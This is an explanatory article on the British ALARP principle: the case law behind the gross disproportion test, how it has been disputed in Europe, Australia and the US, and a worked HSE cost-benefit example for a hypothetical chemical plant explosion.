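# The ALARP principle: how safety law weighs cost against risk, why the judgements are disputed, and why the United States resists them

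## What the ALARP duty requires and the terms it uses

As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is a principle of British safety law. Whoever creates a risk through their work must keep reducing it until the cost of the next safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, illustrates the test with two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff. An employer need not spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, because that is grossly disproportionate, but must spend the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is plainly proportionate.

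Most real decisions are harder. HSE gives the example of weighing the daily expense and supervision needed to make employees wear ear defenders against the chance that some of them will lose their hearing years later.

The test favours safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure fails if its costs exceed its benefits in money terms, so a machine guard that costs £120,000 and prevents £100,000 worth of injury would fail. Under ALARP the employer would very probably have to fit the guard, because a cost one-fifth higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed the point at which the disproportion becomes gross.

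### The duty and who owes it

The duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their staff at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty covers machinery and systems of work, the handling and storage of substances, training and supervision, and the workplace itself, including the ways in and out. Section 3 extends the obligation to people outside the workforce whom the business might harm, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Self-employed people owe the same duty if regulations specify their kind of business. Section 4 applies to those who control non-domestic premises where other people's staff work. Safety specialists call all these people and companies dutyholders.

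Breach is a crime. Where the question is whether a defendant did everything reasonably practicable, section 40 of the Act places the unusual burden on the defendant of proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move that burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what means of protection were practicable (Hansard, 1975). A company that cannot later explain why it left out a measure therefore starts from a weak position.

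Elliott and Appleby report in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that yearly deaths at work in the UK fell from more than 650 when the Act became law to below 200. They give the Act much of the credit but accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. The totals alone are not enough to separate the Act's effect from the effect of those trends.

The Act's general duties use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers mostly say ALARP. The difference is largely grammatical. SFAIRP describes how far a duty extends, and ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once a dutyholder has met it. HSE applies the same tests to both, but court papers must use the phrase in the relevant legislation. In Australia, which borrowed the wording, some practitioners maintain that SFAIRP and ALARP are different legal tests.

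Radiation specialists also use the term "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE in 2014, treats ALARA as meaning essentially the same as the other two terms in its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). In the United States, however, ALARA is a radiation protection term and does not automatically include the British requirement of gross disproportion.

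### How a dutyholder decides

A dutyholder first identifies hazards, meaning things that could cause harm, and then assesses the risk from each, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. HSE limits the search to reasonably foreseeable hazards. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) excludes the collapse of a well-designed and well-maintained building but includes the collapse of a building during demolition. Where the consequences could be catastrophic, dutyholders should also consider very unlikely events, such as a severe earthquake at a major chemical site.

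The dutyholder then applies relevant good practice, meaning the established controls that the regulator accepts as satisfying the law in that situation. Official codes and guidance are the main sources, followed by the work of standards bodies and trade associations. A dutyholder may do something different if it can show that the alternative works at least as well. Common practice across an industry may still fall short of good practice, and the law does not automatically require measures that only a few unusually careful firms take. Good practice applies however brief the exposure. If it calls for a guard over moving parts, the guard must be there even when the machine runs for only a few minutes.

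Once good practice is in place, the dutyholder lists further measures it could take and compares each one with the present situation. It must adopt each measure unless it shows that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Court of Appeal set this test in a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

Under HSE's rules, the cost of a measure includes installation, maintenance, lost output and any temporary shutdown, minus whatever the measure saves the business. Whether the company can afford it is irrelevant. The dutyholder must also count any risk that the measure moves elsewhere. For example, an extractor fan that clears fumes from a workshop may blow them at the public, and that harm must be subtracted from the benefit to workers. If several options are reasonably practicable, the dutyholder must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if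 another is much cheaper.

Few of these decisions involve arithmetic. HSE's inspectors settle the great majority by comparing what a dutyholder does with good practice. The people who established the good practice have already weighed risk against cost, so a dutyholder who follows it need not weigh them again, though the legal duty remains. Even beyond good practice, common sense is often enough. A dutyholder can reject a very expensive measure that would barely reduce the risk, but must adopt a cheap one that would reduce it a lot. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves the detailed ALARP guidance for unusual work without established good practice and for sites where a disaster could happen. Formal cost-benefit analysis is mainly for those cases, and even then it is only one consideration.

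In most British workplaces, the operator is responsible for safety decisions but does not privately weigh money against lives, because regulators and industry have usually agreed beforehand what should be done. The danger is that people come to treat guidance as law. In 2026 ONR published a policy on how its inspectors should use relevant good practice. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy stresses that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept which the law does not prescribe.

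### The tolerability of risk framework

A dutyholder could adopt every measure that passes a cost-benefit test and still leave people in great danger, because the test sets no maximum level of risk. A fixed limit would set one, but could require enormous spending for little gain. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would be even odder. HSE gives the example of a furniture maker having to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory. The tolerability of risk framework combines the three approaches by dividing risk into regions.

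| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the dutyholder can lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the upper and lower figures | The dutyholder must show that the risk is ALARP and keep it under review |
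| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for workers and the public | The regulator seldom presses for more, but the legal duty continues |

The framework grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with a paper in 1988 and revised it after a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point. The revision, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, trusting that somebody is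 controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework from nuclear power to workplace risks in general.

HSE derived the figures largely from risks that people already ran. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced; only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. Over a forty-year career, that adds up to roughly a 4 per cent chance of being killed. HSE set the limit ten times lower for the public, who have not chosen the risk, at about the yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not make people change their behaviour. But workers such as miners may have borne a risk without thinking it fair. HSE offered the numbers as guidelines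 to apply with common sense, and said that final judgements belonged to the people who bear the risks as well as to experts.

The ceilings also "rarely bite", in HSE's words. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These averages were far below 1 in 1,000, though some jobs within each industry were certainly riskier. Public alarm often matters more than the figures for individual risk, particularly when many people could die at once. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

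ONR states that the legal duty applies at every level of risk, and that the framework's regions are a policy for deciding where inspectors spend their time. Diagrams of the framework often carry the label "ALARP" across the middle region, which encourages readers to think, wrongly, that a tolerable risk is automatically ALARP or that the duty lapses once a risk becomes small. No general legal duty requires a risk to be "tolerable". A risk of 1 in 2 million is still unlawful if a cheap and obvious measure would halve it, although an inspector may never investigate it.

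ONR is revising the nuclear assessment principles that contain its numerical targets, and it expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

### Goals, rules and safety cases

A duty to do what is reasonably practicable is a form of goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets an outcome and leaves the means to the dutyholder. Prescriptive regulation states what the dutyholder must do, such as fit a particular valve or avoid a particular chemical. Goal-setting leaves room for new methods and keeps responsibility with the party that knows the plant best. Prescription makes it clearer whether the dutyholder has complied and is easier to enforce, but, as ONR observes of design rules, it takes some of the responsibility away from the dutyholder.

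Britain uses both general duties and prescriptive regulations. HSE starts with the general duties and adds guidance if they prove too vague. Approved Codes of Practice rank above guidance and have a special legal status. A court can find a defendant at fault for departing from one, unless the defendant shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Prescriptive regulations are among HSE's last options. HSE considers them justified where, for example, a hazard is new and needs consistent treatment, or where dutyholders and inspectors would otherwise have too much discretion. British law has long banned certain lead glazes in pottery, and potters cannot justify using them on grounds of reasonable practicability.

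For radioactive materials, asbestos and lead, HSE described rules that combine a fixed exposure limit with a duty on each employer to reduce exposure as far below that limit as is reasonably practicable.

For the most dangerous activities, the dutyholder must also present its reasoning for inspection in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A nuclear operator's safety case sets out what could go wrong and what prevents it, compares the plant with modern standards, and justifies every departure from relevant good practice. ONR expects several independent lines of argument, so that the conclusion does not depend on one calculation. The operator writes the case and the regulator tests it. If the design does not reduce risks ALARP, HSE may reject the safety case or use its powers to stop further work. An ordinary shop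 or office needs only a risk assessment.

### What the United States resists

American regulators weigh cost against safety too. US agencies put a money figure on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. For 50 years, US radiation rules have also required plants and hospitals to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) beneath fixed dose limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to drop that requirement. It would keep the dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach" with specified actions (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, said the principle was a fair idea but had in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures and left them unsure what "reasonable" meant (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator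 prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

That complaint is about the form of the duty. The United States accepts that safety costs money and that somebody must decide when to stop spending. It resists letting the operator make that decision case by case, under a standard whose meaning the operator may learn only when a regulator or court disagrees with its judgement.

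## Edwards v National Coal Board and how courts have read the test since

Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery, one of the pits the National Coal Board took over when Britain nationalised its mines. He was walking along a travelling road, an underground passage miners use to get to and from their work, when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The side fell because of a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind with the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it.

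The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) sets out each side's argument. The Board had reinforced parts of the road with timber, and the claimant's lawyers said it should have timbered the rest. The Board replied that nothing had pointed to this defect, and that to guard against hidden slants it would have to timber every road in every mine, "an altogether impossible burden". The claimant's lawyers answered that cost was irrelevant to the defence, but that if the court did count the cost of timbering every road, it must also count all the miners whom the timber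 would protect.

The trial judge sided with the Board. In 1949 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision, although all three judges accepted that disproportionate cost could be a defence. The Board lost because it had brought too little evidence of either the cost or the risk. The road was only 400 yards long and about half of it was already secure, yet the Board had not shown what securing the rest would cost. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that the Board might have had a defence because it had run the mines for less than a year before the accident. It could have shown that it had a programme for securing roads in order of priority and could not have reached this one in time, but it produced no such programme.

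### Asquith's sentence, part by part

Regulators still rely on a sentence from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment. He took his approach from *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, a House of Lords case reported in 1938, in which an engineer had left a machine unguarded for a few minutes while he repaired it. Lord Atkin thought the time, trouble and expense of protecting people in some other way "so disproportionate" that the mine owner had a defence.

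Asquith began by saying that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The word "reasonably" allows an employer to take cost into account. Where Parliament wrote only "practicable", an employer had to take every feasible step, whatever it cost.

Asquith then said that the owner must make "a computation", weighing "the quantum of risk" against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. He compared the sacrifice with the whole risk, which suits a measure that would remove the danger. Most measures remove only part of the danger, and ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells nuclear inspectors to weigh the sacrifice against the reduction in risk.

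The owner has a defence if there is "a gross disproportion" between the risk and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith did not say how many times the sacrifice must outweigh the risk, and his two phrases may not set the same standard. Someone might well call a cost five times the benefit grossly disproportionate without thinking the benefit insignificant.

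The owner must also prove the disproportion. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the owner loses, as the Board did.

Finally, the owner must make the computation before the accident. Because nobody could have predicted where a slant lay, Asquith seems to have agreed with the trial judge that the relevant cost was that of timbering all the Board's roads. His colleagues looked mainly at the road where Edwards died. The choice matters less than the Board supposed, because timbering every road costs far more than timbering one but also protects far more people. If the roads are alike, the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same. A large total cost is a better reason for doing the work in stages than for not doing it.

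Only Asquith used the word "gross". Tucker said that cost should count for less as the risk grows. Lord Justice Singleton doubted that cost should count at all, but accepted Lord Atkin's words as a guide. Elliott and Appleby rightly point out that Asquith found too little evidence to make the comparison, so the court never applied the gross disproportion test to the facts. They are less convincing on the 1911 duty. They say that it was unconditional, and that the judges set a high threshold because they were reading in an exception that Parliament had not written, but section 102(8) of the Act contained that exception.

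### Marshall v Gotham: "disproportionate" without "gross"

Five years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided a case about a similar death, *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). The roof of a gypsum mine had fallen because of slickenside, an unusual geological condition that no known method could detect before a fall. The owners had tested the roof by tapping it but had not propped it. The claimant argued that the owners had to prop the roof because it was possible to do so. The Lords rejected this argument and found for the owners.

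Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges spoke of gross disproportion, though two referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Reid said that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. Here the danger was very rare, and propping would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. Props would have given far from complete protection and might have given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that the ratio of risk to sacrifice could settle the question by itself.

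A hidden defect killed a man in each mine, but the owners in *Marshall* had evidence that the danger was rare and the remedy limited. The Coal Board had offered no comparable evidence, and half of its road was timbered, which suggested that the work was feasible.

### Section 40 and the presumption of innocence

*Edwards* and *Marshall* were claims for compensation. Under the 1974 Act the same failure is a crime, yet section 40 still puts the burden of proof on the defendant. Jurors may therefore have to convict an employer even if they are unsure whether the employer could have done more.

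Mr Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, challenged that rule under the European Convention on Human Rights after a reversing JCB crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The trial judge had told the jury that Davies must prove his defence on the balance of probabilities, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2002 that section 40 makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", but held that this was justified.

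The Court of Appeal's *R. v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021) summarises the reasons for putting the burden of proof on the defendant. People who run a business have chosen to enter a regulated activity and know their own operations. In complicated cases the defendant may have the only relevant expertise, and prosecutors might struggle to prove what it should have done. If they had to, the trial would examine the regulator's proposals instead of the defendant's conduct. The defendant also did not face prison. Finally, the prosecution must first show that the defendant owed a duty and breached the safety standard. *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) calls that stage "not a formality", since the cause of an accident may be unknown or open to debate.

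The point about prison stopped applying in 2008, when Parliament introduced sentences of up to two years. The House of Lords still approved the *Davies* ruling that year in *R v Chargot*, saying that the change did not make the burden disproportionate.

In 2021 a nursing home company and one of its directors, facing trial over a resident who had died of burns from scalding bath water, tried to reopen the question of who bears the burden of proof. Their lawyers argued that prosecutors could manage it, because investigators now have ample powers and both sides call expert witnesses in virtually every such case. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal because *Chargot* bound it, so it did not have to decide whether this practical argument was right. Only the Supreme Court or Parliament can now change the rule.

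### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British test too lenient to employers. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It let member states limit an employer's responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events, and its preamble said that safety should not yield to "purely economic considerations". The Commission complained to Britain in 1997 and sued in 2005. It argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers escape responsibility by showing that safety cost too much. It also pointed out that Britain and Ireland had asked for the phrase during drafting and the other negotiators had refused.

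Britain argued before a European court that its law was strict. It said that an employer was automatically guilty unless it proved that the sacrifice needed to avert a risk was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that courts took no account of the employer's finances. The government thus treated Asquith's formula as the meaning of British law.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive did not oblige countries to make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission also claimed that the British phrase weakened the safety duty itself but, like the Coal Board, it failed to prove its case. It had conceded that employers need not remove every risk, and it had not explained clearly what else the duty required.

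That is narrower than a ruling that the British test satisfies European law. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity". McDonald, writing in the *New Law Journal*, warned that the Advocate General's opinion might still lead to a tougher test, although it also favoured dismissing the case.

### Baker v Quantum: "an unjustified gloss"

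Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. A government code of practice published in 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

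The Court of Appeal found in her favour. Lady Justice Smith held that what is objectively unsafe does not change with time, and that an employer could omit a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden and the risk. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reported that the employers appealed and won by three votes to two. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), Lord Mance held that courts must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. An ordinary employer who kept to the 1972 code had therefore not broken the law. Lord Mance also called Smith's disproportion requirement "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the Act required employers only to do all that was reasonably practicable.

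The remark is persuasive but does not bind other courts, because English judges must follow only the reasoning on which a higher court's decision rests. Lord Mance had already decided that the workplace was safe, and he acknowledged that the correctness of Smith's approach to reasonable practicability did "not strictly arise". He was also criticising the word "substantial", not "gross", although the objection that "substantial" is an unjustified addition would apply equally to "gross".

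Later in 2011 the Court of Appeal could have settled the matter in *R v Tangerine Confectionery*, which concerned criminal convictions under the 1974 Act. The court followed *Baker* on other points but did not rule on gross disproportion.

Regulators have not adopted Lord Mance's view. ONR still tells its inspectors to apply gross disproportion, citing *Edwards* and later rulings as authority. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, disagrees with ONR. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had urged a government taskforce to replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality, and the taskforce agreed. Nail attributes the "unjustified gloss" remark to the Court, which overstates its authority, because it was one judge's comment on a point the Court did not need to decide.

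Elliott and Appleby would lower the standard much further for criminal cases. They argue that a conviction should require a worse failing than an order to pay compensation. At the time, the Department for Transport valued preventing one death at £1.5 million, and Elliott and Appleby suggested a criminal threshold of about a third of that. Under that threshold, an employer could omit a measure worth almost three times its cost without committing a crime. They reason that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but section 40 exempts the question of what was reasonably practicable from that rule.

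The word may matter less in court than in these arguments. Gilles found that English judges balance risk and cost by impression, without trying to measure either. Gilles therefore suspects that in most negligence cases it makes little difference whether judges require a cost to be disproportionate to the benefit or merely greater than it, as in the American negligence formula. A precise multiple matters more to an engineer preparing a cost-benefit analysis for a regulator.

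### Australia's statutory wording

Australian legislators put the word "grossly" into the statute. Section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, lists what a dutyholder must weigh. The list starts with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, what the dutyholder knew or ought to have known, and which controls were available and suitable. Cost comes last, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk".

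The Australian Act is worded more clearly than the British legislation, so an Australian judge cannot dismiss "grossly" as a gloss added by the courts. However, the Act makes gross disproportion only one of several relevant matters. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant failed to do what was reasonably practicable, which gives Australian employers a lighter burden of proof than British ones.

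### What a court examines, and how hindsight enters

British courts rely heavily on good practice. ONR expects Approved Codes of Practice to carry the most weight and unwritten industry practice the least. But in *Baker*, Lord Dyson said that following a code might not protect an employer from a negligence claim if industry lobbying had weakened the code, or if it had fallen behind the science.

Courts also use a defendant's own documents to judge what it knew. Pretty Polly, another of the knitting companies in *Baker*, had an internal memorandum from 1982 with a table of expected hearing damage. After 40 years at 85 decibels, 10 per cent of workers would suffer some damage, and at 90 decibels 21 per cent would. The trial judge held that Pretty Polly and another large employer knew enough by early 1983 that they should have begun protecting their workers by 1985, while ordinary employers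 had until 1990. The Supreme Court restored that ruling. Guy Warwick, where there was no evidence that anyone had heard of the 1972 code, benefited from the later date. A company that studies a hazard can therefore become liable sooner than one that does not, although employers must still keep reasonably up to date.

Rating a risk as "tolerable" gives an employer little protection. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2016, the employer, Cordia, had given that rating to the risk of its home carers slipping, which implied that no further controls were needed. A carer slipped on an icy path, and Cordia lost because it had not properly considered giving its staff attachments to stop their shoes slipping.

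A court should judge a precaution by what the defendant knew or ought to have known before the accident. Asquith's computation is made as of that time, and Lord Mance objected that Smith's approach would apply today's view of safety to the past. But an accident is also evidence of the risk. In *Chargot*, where a man was killed driving a dumper truck, the Court of Appeal treated the accident as proof that the risk had been real. According to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, prosecutors then argued that any accident to an employee was enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. The *Tangerine* judgment established that the risk must also have been foreseeable, though both companies in that case still lost.

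Hindsight also affects which precautions a court considers. Singleton looked only at the 400-yard road where Edwards died, which would have needed a couple of hundred yards of timber to make safe. Before the fall, the Board had a whole network of roads and no means of knowing which one contained the slant. In the nursing home case, prosecutors could point to a faulty valve on one bath. The company had to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more about that valve, although before the accident it was one of many things that might have gone wrong. A defendant's best answer is a dated record of the options it compared and its reasons for rejecting them, which lets a court see that it weighed the risk before anyone died.

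## A chemical plant explosion: working out whether a cost is grossly disproportionate

No court has set a numerical threshold for gross disproportion, but an engineer deciding whether to buy a safety system often needs one. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which the regulator wrote for its own inspectors, includes a worked example about an imaginary chemical plant where a process could explode.

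### The calculation

The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its estimated probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

The company first multiplies the number of casualties by the money value of preventing each one, which comes to about £37.1 million for one explosion. It then multiplies this amount by the chance of an explosion during the plant's life, which is 1 in 4,000.

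| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total is small because the explosion will probably never happen. The expected number of deaths is 20 divided by 4,000, or one death for every 200 plants like this one.

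In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than £9,283. Under ALARP, it may omit a measure only if

C > k × B

where C is the net cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it averts, and k is the disproportion factor. HSE thinks a factor above 10 unlikely here and uses 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. If it wants to use a smaller factor, it must justify it.

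HSE offers this as a coarse way of screening measures, and a company cannot use it to excuse poor engineering or an intolerable risk.

### Which costs count

Besides installation, maintenance and lost output, the company may count running costs and training. A shutdown counts only if its sole purpose is to install the measure. The company may not count other people's costs or the price of a deluxe version of the measure. If lost output is a major factor in the decision, the company must show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the conclusion. Output that is only delayed counts for much less. When an oil platform stops for safety work, the oil stays in the field, so the operator can count lost interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil.

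ONR narrowly qualifies the rule that a company's ability to pay is irrelevant. Difficulties in prioritising work, or in having the means to do it, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" a measure involves. Lord Justice Tucker suggested a similar allowance in *Edwards*.

HSE does not require a company to consider its reputation, share price or market share, although these can strongly influence what it decides to spend.

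Savings reduce C, while safety benefits increase B, and the difference matters because k multiplies only B. Suppose that rebuilding the plant after an explosion would cost £50 million. Avoiding a 1-in-4,000 chance of that bill is worth £12,500. The most the company might have to spend rises from £93,000 to about £105,000 if it treats this amount as a saving, or to about £218,000 if it treats it as a safety benefit.

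The checklist normally counts avoided damage as a saving. It makes an exception for rebuilding safety-related plant, such as a hazardous waste treatment plant, and HSE acknowledges that this can favour safety. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites until HSE withdrew it, listed lost asset value and higher insurance premiums among the possible benefits. A company could therefore have doubled or halved its limit by choosing which HSE document to follow.

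### Where the disproportion factor comes from

The usual factors date from the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. John Locke, a director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. HSE says its nuclear inspectors started from these numbers and its inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb. It also says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and inspectors must judge each case separately.

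The factor rises with the risk because HSE expects a company to pay more for the same reduction when people are already close to an intolerable level of danger. Above that level, cost hardly matters. If the factor stayed at 2 right up to that level, a tiny increase in risk would change the company's duty from modest spending to almost unlimited spending. A more probable accident also increases B, so the formula gives weight to high risks twice.

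HSE's documents differ on what a factor of 10 means. In the checklist, 10 is about the highest factor anyone is likely to need. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous installations, 10 is the minimum at the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk. No individual's risk from the imaginary plant is near that boundary. Even someone certain to die if the plant exploded would face a yearly risk of only 1 in 100,000 from the explosion, a tenth of the limit for the public. HSE chose 10 because so many people could be hurt at once. A company that persuaded HSE to accept a factor of 3 would have to spend at most about £28,000.

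The inspectors' guidance also contains a shortcut for calculating the factor. It divides the cost of a measure by the number of deaths prevented, then by the value of preventing a fatality. For a £93,000 measure at this plant, the shortcut gives a factor of about 14, which is well over the borderline, while the checklist would put the same measure on the borderline. The shortcut gives a higher factor because it ignores the injuries.

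The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), asked train operators and other companies how they made these decisions. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) reports "a lack of consistency" in how they tested what was reasonably practicable. Few operators had a usual ratio. Transport for London typically used 3 to 1, as did ScotRail when it considered safety recommendations after a derailment at Carmont. Locke's figure for workers was three, but a derailment also endangers passengers. ORR supports a higher factor where one accident could kill many people. In a follow-up letter, Godfrey and Hines, two ORR directors, said new industry tools should make the judgements more consistent.

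### How far each input can move the answer

The accident probability is usually the weakest input. HSE tells its inspectors that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Recalculating the example with the probability ten times higher and ten times lower gives these limits on what the company might have to spend:

| Yearly probability | Benefit (B) | Limit if k = 2 | Limit if k = 3 | Limit if k = 10 |
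|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £92,800 | £186,000 | £278,000 | £928,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £9,280 | £18,600 | £27,800 | £92,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £928 | £1,860 | £2,780 | £9,280 |

A company that accepts the lowest probability estimate can also argue for a low factor, because the factor rises with risk. It could then stop spending at £1,860. An inspector who applies the same formula to the same plant, but accepts the highest estimate and uses a factor of 10, would expect it to spend up to £928,000, about 500 times as much.

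HSE's safeguard is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE is not convinced that a cost below three times the limit is grossly disproportionate, unless the company has already used the most cautious value for that input. The company at the imaginary plant might therefore have to install a £200,000 system, even though it costs more than twice the limit. If the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten, the company might have to install measures costing up to £928,000, so the calculation can rule out only very expensive ones.

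#### The value of preventing a fatality

The checklist still uses money values from 2003. ORR puts the British value of preventing a death at £2,467,000 for 2024. Using that figure, but leaving the injury values unchanged, raises the limit in the example from £93,000 to about £149,000. The rail industry's safety body has since revised the value, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, and pipeline operators also updated it in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

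The American figure is more than four times the British value. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, or about £10.9 million at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. Part of the gap arises because British officials rely on surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, while American officials look mainly at the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

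At the American value, eliminating the explosion is worth about £57,000. A US agency doing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the cost directly with that sum. A British company using the 2024 value would need a disproportion factor of just under 4 to reach the same limit. With a lower factor, the American calculation would justify more spending than the British one, even though the United States has no general requirement of gross disproportion.

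Officials must also decide whether to value every death equally. HSE's checklist doubles the figure for deaths from cancer. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled its figure for people under 18, to a maximum of about $26 million. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had told it that its approach had "no sound rationale".

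#### Discounting

Discounting means giving future money less weight than present money. In its 2003 figures, HSE discounts costs by at least 3.5 per cent a year, but health and safety benefits by no more than 1.5 per cent. It uses a lower rate for benefits because it expects people to value safety more as they become richer.

The explosion example ignores discounting, which could change the decision in either direction. Suppose a £90,000 shutdown system, paid for today, would eliminate the risk. Without discounting, the system costs less than the £93,000 limit, so the company would have to buy it. Discounting 25 years of benefits at 1.5 per cent lowers the limit to about £77,000, so the company would not have to buy it.

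Suppose that extra inspections costing £4,000 a year would eliminate the risk instead. Over 25 years they would cost £100,000, above the undiscounted limit. Discounted at 3.5 per cent, they would cost about £66,000, below the £77,000 limit, so the company must carry them out. HSE advises caution when a company rejects a measure by discounting over more than 50 years. The Treasury's appraisal manual, revised in February 2026, now also advises analysts to test the effect of the discount rate, as the transport appraisal notice *Forthcoming change* (2026) explains.

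#### Which measures the company compares

The company also decides which measures to include in the calculation and what to compare them with. Suppose it could buy either the £90,000 shutdown system or a £40,000 alarm that would reduce the risk by 80 per cent. Without discounting, both are reasonably practicable at a factor of 10 when compared with doing nothing. The company must then choose the shutdown system, because it leaves less risk.

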